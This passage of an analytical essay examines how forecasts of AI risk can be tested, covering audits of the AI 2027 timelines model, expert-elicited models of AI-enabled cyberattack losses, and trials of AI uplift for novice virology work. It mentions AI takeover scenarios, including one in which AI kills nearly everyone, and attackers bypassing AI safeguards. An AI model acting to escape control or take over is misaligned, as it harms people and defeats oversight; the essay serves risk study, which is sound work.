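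Carlsmith moved only "somewhat" towards the superforecasters after reading their reviews, and gave three reasons. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. He was unsure how far to defer to bare numbers from people whose record on long-term questions is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

The doubt about superforecasters' record has held up well. The 2025 results showed that they had badly underestimated AI progress, and that short-run accuracy did not predict people's views on extinction. But the same results are also a reason not to defer to Carlsmith, who has no record on long-term questions either. He says he has already allowed for disagreement, which is a fair warning against double counting, but it would be more convincing if he had said by how much.

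His first reason is the weakest, because nearly everyone in the tournament could have said the same about the other side. Someone who is unpersuaded may have good judgement or may be stubborn, and by Kahneman and Klein's account they can't tell which. He acknowledged that he resembled the tournament's experts in this respect, and said he wanted to think more about how to respond to such disagreements.

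Neither the superforecasters' 1% nor Carlsmith's confidence in his own reasoning is well enough supported to overrule the other. The superforecasters' reviews are more useful for showing which premises to examine. Their largest disagreement with Carlsmith is over the fifth premise, which he gave 40% and they gave 5%. Someone who wants to use their judgement against his model would need to explain why people would almost always regain control after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

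## Testing a model before its outcome can be observed

People can test a published formal model by checking its code for mistakes, trying unusual inputs, rebuilding it in a different way, and comparing its early predictions with events. These tests can reveal faults long before anyone learns the final outcome, but they can't prove that the model is right.

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, 1994) explains why nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true. A mathematician can prove a theorem because the axioms contain everything that matters. The climate or a body of groundwater is an open system, so influences from outside the model can change what happens, and nobody can measure everything inside it. Even if a model's prediction comes true, a different model might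 have made the same prediction, or two mistakes might have cancelled out. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not which part.

Jay Forrester and Peter Senge, who simulated social and economic systems, argued in *Tests for Building Confidence in System Dynamics Models* (1980) that no single test can validate a model. They thought people could reasonably trust a model more as it passed more tests of different kinds.

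### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company automates programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence within about a year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The accompanying timelines model, built by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecasts only the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of 30 copies of each of a company's programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The superhuman coder is a step towards the catastrophe in the scenario, so people may be able to check the forecast within a few years.

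The model uses the 80% time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would have a horizon of six weeks of human work, and Lifland guessed ten years. They then extrapolated the horizon from 15 minutes in 2025 until it reached those levels, allowing for AI to speed up the research.

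They gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In one, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Call the starting horizon H₀, the length of the first doubling T₀, and the reduction α. The first n doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

If we call this total time t and rearrange, we get (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − αt/T₀. Taking logarithms gives the number of doublings, n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α). The horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, so

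H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

When α is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon goes to infinity as the expression in the first brackets shrinks to zero, which happens when t reaches T₀/α. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that is after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon, because T₀/α doesn't depend on H₀.

### Checking the code

The physicist titotal, who warned people against basing life decisions on the model, also read its roughly 300 lines of code. The written description of the makers' preferred version, "benchmarks and gaps", began with a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, but the code never used that curve. Instead, each forecaster had typed in a range of dates for when AI would match the best human score. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates, and agreed to explain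 this more clearly. titotal also wrongly accused the makers of leaving the dates out of their description, and apologised. The dates were in a table.

The makers had also shared a graph of the scenario's predicted time horizons that didn't come from the model. On the graph, each doubling took 15% less time than the last, instead of the model's 10%, and AI's effect on research was left out. Lifland later compared the graph with the simulations that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and found it was barely within their range. Followers of the project had seen new AI systems land almost exactly on the graph's line, but this was very little evidence for the model because the line didn't come from it. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the new systems would have been slightly above the correct line. They paid titotal $500 for finding this and other errors.

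A calculation that matches its description can still rest on bad assumptions, and reviewers have to read that description to find them. Hundreds of people commented on the *AI 2027* story before publication, but its writers later said that almost none of them had looked at the description of the timelines model.

### Trying extreme inputs

Forrester and Senge recommend checking that a model behaves sensibly under extreme conditions. A simulated factory with no materials, for example, should produce no goods. A Reddit user applied a similar test to the timelines model by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI this limited could do essentially nothing, yet the most likely date for a superhuman coder in the simulations was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

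The formula explains the result. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach ten years of human work, assuming 2,000 hours of work per year and ignoring any help from AI.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting AI 60 billion times worse delays the predicted date by more than 13 years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. The modelers had split their probability between these two kinds of growth, which is probably why the median moved by years while the most likely date hardly moved.

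This shows that, on the faster curve, the date depends very little on how capable AI is today. It depends mostly on T₀ and α, so a forecaster needs good evidence for both. The curve can still be useful, since many formulas work over a limited range and fail outside it, and nobody proposed forecasting from a 15-nanosecond AI.

There was little evidence for α. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, Lifland recalled that he simply chose a reduction of 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable. He argues for some reduction because he expects AI to eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many new skills, while going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires few.

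titotal objected that near the end of the curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of human work in about five weeks. The model counts speed-ups from AI research separately, so ordinary progress by human researchers would have to produce this jump. Developers can't build many new computers or train many new systems in five weeks, and titotal suspected that the makers had counted the benefits of automated research twice.

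### Varying the numbers and the shape

In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller changes the inputs to see which ones matter. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the first doubling an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. With α, the reduction in each successive doubling time, fixed at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 to 90 months. They gave α no range, although it matters just as much. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months when α is 15% and after 90 months when α is 5%. Lifland added a range for α in the model's first revision.

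A sensitivity analysis can also be falsely reassuring if the modeller tests too narrow a range. The model's makers assumed that AI scores on RE-Bench would level off at 2.0, and reported that any ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 gave a similar date for AI matching the best human score, 1.5. titotal pointed out that every ceiling they tried was above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. The makers had some reason to expect high scores, since AI could in principle improve on the existing human solutions, but their test couldn't show whether that expectation was right.

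Changing the numbers also leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, as it did in Froolow's checks of his survey model. titotal therefore fitted two different curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the 11 data points about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. In total, titotal drew six curves that could be defended with plausible arguments about which data to trust. Their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

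Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they found titotal's alternative less plausible than their own curve, though they conceded that their choice was fairly arbitrary. They may be right about the plausibility, and titotal didn't claim that the six curves were equally likely. But if the data can't distinguish between two curves, a forecaster who picks one is relying on judgement, even though a simulation produces the date.

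### Running the model on the past

A backtest compares what a model would have predicted from earlier data with what then happened. titotal ran a slightly different test, running the timelines model backwards from 2025. According to the model's formula for AI's effect on research, progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3% to 30%. His parameters were therefore inconsistent with his stated belief, and it was possible to see this without knowing when a superhuman coder would arrive.

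A commenter suggested repairing the formula by treating progress as the sum of a human part and an AI part, with only the AI part growing exponentially. The AI part then shrinks towards zero in the past while the human part remains. Another commenter doubted that it was fair to run the formula backwards, since researchers don't use AI tools until the tools are useful. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast for later years, but it implies that the formula is wrong for the period when we can check it.

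Lifland gives some weight to past data but not much. He told AXRP that he expects the horizon to become infinite eventually because of an argument about future AI, and that he would expect this even if recent progress had been perfectly regular. He therefore thinks it would be a bit like cheating to cite a recent speed-up as support. This is honest, but it means that matching past data can't support the assumption if no past pattern would count against it.

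Backtests are also weaker when the modeller has already used the historical data to set the model's parameters. A later version of the model simulates AI progress from the early 2010s and adjusts one parameter until the results fit. That is a sensible way to choose the parameter, but it means the good fit is not an independent test of the model. In a stricter backtest, the modeller would set the parameters without the last few years of data, then check how well the model predicts those years.

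### Rebuilding the model

Rebuilding a model from its written description requires making every hidden assumption explicit. titotal did part of this work on the timelines model, whose description contained almost no equations. The model's makers then did the rest, and in December 2025 AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old version.

With Lifland's middle estimates, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last, and in September 2028 if every doubling took the same time. The new model predicted December 2031. Its developers attributed the difference of nearly five years between the January 2027 and December 2031 dates to four changes.

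| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff at the leading company grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from changes to what the model included and how its parts fitted together. Varying the old model's inputs would not have revealed that it left out the computing power needed for experiments. Forrester and Senge call checking for such omissions a test of boundary adequacy.

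The two-year item came partly from a bug and partly from a mistake about diminishing returns. Software improvements get harder to find, but the old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast. Suppose one doubling of software efficiency takes people 12 months and the next takes 24. If AI doubles their speed, they take 6 and 12 months, so progress is soon back to its original pace. titotal's backwards run had already pointed to a problem in this part of the model, but hadn't identified the mistake about diminishing returns.

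The same team built both versions, so the second was not an independent check. AI Futures Project compares several related models from other groups. Epoch AI's GATE gives a median of 2034 for AGI, a few years later than Tom Davidson's model does with updated data. Rough agreement between separate teams is more reassuring than agreement within one, but these models aren't fully independent either, because they all extrapolate computing power and software progress.

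### From the model's date to the forecaster's date

Each of the makers adjusts the model's result into an "all-things-considered" forecast, which allows for whatever the model leaves out. The original 2025 model came with such a forecast but, according to titotal, the only explanation given was a mention of geopolitics and the economy.

The explanations have since improved a lot. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032. His two main reasons were possible shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes in the model, and he linked to a list of the other adjustments he had considered. The model's dates conflicted with Kokotajlo's feeling that full coding automation was less than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, keeping its median but widening the range in both directions. He also mentioned private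 information that pointed to earlier dates.

Readers can therefore see the figures before and after each adjustment, and most of the reasons, but they can't check Kokotajlo's private information or reproduce an allowance for unknown mistakes. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, came closest to making his adjustments repeatable. He thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. For the time from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, he set explicit rules, such as a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulations.

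Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes is harder to justify than it looks. He had also set his forecast later than the original model's, and was glad he had when the team found errors that had made the model's dates too early. Those errors were good evidence that the new model might contain errors too, but much weaker evidence that the new errors would also make its dates too early. Publishing both his forecast and the model's at least lets people score the model and the adjustment separately once the date is known.

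### New evidence and earlier dates

In 2026 the forecasts began moving back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's April update brought Lifland's median for an automated coder forward to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons had been doubling about every four months, faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because a new AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Unlike the doubling time, which other people can measure, the required horizon can't be measured until an automated coder exists, so Kokotajlo's change to this model input was a judgement.

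In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

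That date is sensitive to today's uplift, and estimates of today's uplift vary widely. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which would cut the wait to 13 months. METR estimated an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because programmers who find AI most useful were less willing to take part in its study. An uplift of 1.2 would make the wait 33 months.

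All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's result before setting his uplift inputs. It would be a better test if a separate group chose the inputs for each method.

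The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as technically possible. This makes them harder to score, because if governments or companies slow AI down and the forecast dates pass without an automated coder, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were wrong.

### Grading the story so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each measured quantity had moved as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of that pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Their averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, but the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%.

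By August the team's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, but they had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the two figures don't cover quite the same set. The story's section on mid-2026 was less accurate than the earlier ones. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power, which the team thought it would have heard about if it had happened. The team's largest numerical error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get.

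Kokotajlo uses the pace to adjust the story's dates. Something that happens 20 months into the story takes about 27 months at 75% of the pace and 33 months at 60%. He calculated this way that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 or early 2028. The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, but progress in the story accelerates because AI takes over more of the research. If that acceleration is weaker than in the story, the delay will grow.

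Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are only weak evidence about what comes afterwards, because many people who don't expect an intelligence explosion also expected AI to get much better at coding. Suppose early predictions about this accurate had a 60% chance if the story's worldview is right, and a 50% chance if a rival view of fast but steady progress is right. Their accuracy would then favour the story's worldview by only 6 to 5.

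The team revised its forecast for a later step while its early predictions were proving fairly accurate. In the original model, once AI had automated AI research, each doubling of its effect on research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the December 2025 model's middle case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments is improving, and the doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. Growth in computing power can still produce a fast takeoff in the new model. The 2025 grading could not have shown which figure was right. The early predictions are even weaker evidence about whether AI would then want to kill people.

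### The surprise of November 2026

Intermediate predictions can also turn out to be too low. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with wide uncertainty, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches about five months later. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of at least this much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

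All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. This is more advanced than an automated coder. Roughly, a company that had it would prefer AI alone to the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model but used only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a standard way to update on new evidence, but it assumes that one of the model's simulated futures is roughly right. A result that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model and thought that, if it was flawed, there was a 20% chance of seeing such an acceleration. After seeing it, her confidence should fall to about 44%. Lifland and colleagues accept that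 the model was wrong somewhere, and they looked for the reason without reaching a firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 and one of which gave mid-2028.

METR's estimate is hard to check. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

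Other data suggest that AI is less useful in practice than the forecasts imply. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than those it can complete in METR's tests. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam and METR could both be right, because METR's new estimate is based on scores on clearly specified tests and most real work is messier. If so, it matters a great deal which kind of task limits AI research, and we can't learn that from the model's time horizons.

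Reactions outside the team have varied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, predicts very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi is more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the shift towards earlier dates is right, but complains that people should have given it much more attention months ago, when AI companies were already describing the acceleration.

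### A bad argument for a date that may be right

titotal's audit showed that the timelines model gave very little support for a superhuman coder in 2027. It didn't show that one wouldn't arrive then, and some of titotal's own curves reach that milestone by 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar point in their reply, arguing that the criticisms didn't overturn 2027 as a serious possibility.

The date in *AI 2027* didn't come from the published timelines model. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, before METR had published its time horizons, and that the model was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. According to a note later added to *AI 2027*, 2027 was the team's most likely single year at publication, but their medians were later. Discrediting the model therefore removes little of the original reason for the date, but the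 model also never gave readers much reason to believe the date beyond Kokotajlo's judgement.

The old model's treatment of diminishing returns was a mistake, and correcting it reduced the predicted speed-up from AI before full coding automation. If METR's estimate is right, the speed-up is now larger than the corrected model allowed for. A better-reasoned model can give a worse prediction, particularly when it contains other errors that nobody has found. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the model's curve will still have been a poor reason to expect it, because the curve gives nearly the same date for an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon.

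## Models of AI misuse whose steps can be measured

Researchers can already check some inputs to models of how people might misuse AI. They can study the attacks that criminals make on companies' computers every day and test whether a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory, whereas nobody can observe a superhuman coder yet. When an expert finds a misuse model's result implausible, data can therefore sometimes settle part of the dispute.

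### A model of losses from cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each of its models multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product, then subtracts the harm expected without AI.

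The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for ransomware, in which criminals extort money from a company by blocking access to its data or threatening to publish it.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 47% |
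| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $47.5 million | 2.4 | 100% |

No input rises by more than half, yet the expected loss more than doubles. To get the shares in the last column, we divide the logarithm of each ratio by the logarithm of the total ratio, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. Murray and colleagues divide up their increases the same way.

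An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues based the "without AI" values on police reports, security companies' figures and case studies, mostly from before AI was much use to attackers. A security expert reviewed each model.

They then needed to know how AI would change each input. AI developers already publish scores on Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. But nobody has data linking these scores to real attacks, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the link. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this for a single step of an attack.

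Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. Each estimated ten inputs to a model of ransomware attacks against small companies, at five levels of AI ability. Each level meant that AI could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. For each of the 50 estimates, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, then answered again.

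Finally, Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run they picked one expert at random and drew every input from that person's distributions, so unlike Froolow, they did not mix different people's answers.

Repeating this for all nine models would have taken thousands of estimates. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

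### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine models, AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. The input that contributed most to the increase varied between models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

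The surprising result was that AI reduced the expected loss in the other two models, which covered espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools of that quality might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues noticed that the arithmetic contributed too. For quantities such as damage, they used a distribution whose mean is

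(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely damage without AI is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $21 million and a mean of $5 million. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely damage to $3 million, with a range of $2 million to $4 million, the mean falls to $3 million. The modelled loss is smaller because the range is narrower, even though the expert predicted worse attacks. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the original data, so someone who found the reduction absurd would have been right to look for a fault.

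The phishing model gives the largest increase, but that result is also doubtful. Phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark measures, so the model's benchmarks are among the least relevant.

Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the increase in total loss calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the humans were right, the other eight models' estimates may be far too low. But some of the human judgements were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

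Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a review that found a serious lack of data on rare, costly attacks. The models also leave out improvements in defences and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. If losses rise less than predicted, the experts may have overestimated AI's effect, or defenders may have responded well.

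Even so, these models are easier to test than a model of extinction. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that people can quickly see that a model needs reviewing if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses don't visibly change.

### A forecast whose condition came true early

Researchers can also link AI's abilities to harm by asking people for conditional forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory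 experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach that milestone after 2030. The Institute checked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

So the forecast of the milestone was wrong by more than five years, and the prediction of what would follow is still untested. Even 2028 will provide little evidence, because such an epidemic is unlikely that year whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. It would take about 57 years without one to favour the lower figure by two to one.

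Still, the early milestone gives some reason to doubt the 1.5%. AI may have improved faster than the experts expected, in which case their conditional forecast may be as good as before. Or the test may have been easier for AI than they thought, in which case passing it would mean less than they assumed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* notes that the test doesn't measure danger itself, and that a person may already need considerable expertise to ask such detailed questions.

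A comparison in the study also suggests that the experts overrated the test. In a different scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That sounds much more dangerous than a good test result, yet the median estimate was lower, at 1.25%. (It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented people from bypassing safeguards and the law required checks on synthetic DNA orders.) The two medians are close and the experts were very uncertain, so this may be noise, but it would be worth asking individual experts whether they gave the milder scenario the higher probability.

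### What happened when beginners tried

A randomised trial can measure one of the missing links directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

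Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI either seriously hindering people or considerably helping them.

Results on partial progress favoured the AI group, which had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together, which estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

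It is better for a risk modeller to use the whole range from 0.74 to 2.62, centred on about 1.4, than to conclude from the lack of a significant difference that AI has no effect. If every potential attacker were a beginner and the risk were proportional to beginners' success, a baseline of 0.3% a year would become about 0.43%, with a range of 0.22% to 0.79%. Even the top of that range is only about half the experts' 1.5%.

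The trial comes closest to testing the conditional forecast, because it took place after o3 had matched the virologists. AI systems of that generation evidently didn't make beginners five times as successful in eight weeks. But the experts may have expected AI to help trained biologists more than beginners, or to help people who have longer to practise. The trial also tested systems from mid-2025, and AI has improved since then, so modellers should date the 1.4 figure and replace it when someone repeats the trial with newer systems.

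### How well people predicted the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasters' median predictions for the share of beginners who would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
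| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain. People expected too much of AI in the laboratory, whereas in the earlier study they expected too little of it on a test. A forecaster therefore can't correct experts' views of AI by always adjusting them in the same direction.

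Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, little more than double, and to 1.3% when they imagined half of the participants succeeding with AI. Multiplying the baseline by five and ten would have given 1.5% and 3%. The forecasters' answers are sensible if beginners account for only part of the danger, since the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people. If beginners account for a third of the baseline risk, a fivefold improvement raises the total to 0.3% × (1/3 × 5 + 2/3), or 0.7%, and a tenfold improvement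 raises it to 1.2%. On the same assumption, the 1.4-fold improvement in the actual trial would raise the risk only to 0.34%.

### A threshold defined by a trial

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. Righetti built the model around a result that a trial could produce. Its six inputs are the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share whom other obstacles would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

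Righetti supposes that a trial finds that AI increases the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, and that a panel of experts finds AI's help with planning satisfactory. The model's annual probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so the model is consistent with almost no change or with an epidemic about every eight years. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they had read Righetti's analysis before giving their estimates.

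Hong and colleagues set different tasks and recruited less experienced people, so their trial doesn't directly test whether AI has reached this threshold. It does show how large a suitable trial would need to be. At the top of its confidence interval, AI would multiply the 6.6% success rate by 2.62, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points, so the main result from its 153 participants couldn't quite rule out a ten-point increase on its own. Researchers would need roughly 160 people in each group, about twice as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

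### Scoring experts before weighting them

Murray and colleagues gave each of their nine experts equal weight. This choice strongly affects the average when a few experts give very high answers. Suppose eight experts say that AI will double losses and one says it will multiply them by 50. With equal weights, the average multiplier is 7.3. It falls to 3.0 if the ninth expert has 2% of the total weight and rises to 26 if that expert has half. In the human experts' results, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of high values strongly influenced it.

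The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to choose the weights by first testing the experts. They answer perhaps ten or twenty questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The researchers then calculate two scores.

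The first is a calibration score. Over many questions, the truth should fall below an expert's range 5% of the time, in its lower part 45% of the time, in its upper part 45% of the time, and above it 5% of the time. If the observed shares are s₁ to s₄, the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, and there are N questions, the researchers calculate

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

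The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, show a mismatch with the true values at least as large as the one observed. The second score measures how informative the expert is, and is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben each answer 20 questions. Ann's ranges miss the truth once at each end, as they should, so her calibration score is 1. Ben's miss it three times at each end, so his score is about 0.10. Even if Ben's narrower ranges make him twice as informative, Ann gets about 83% of the weight. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving narrow ranges.

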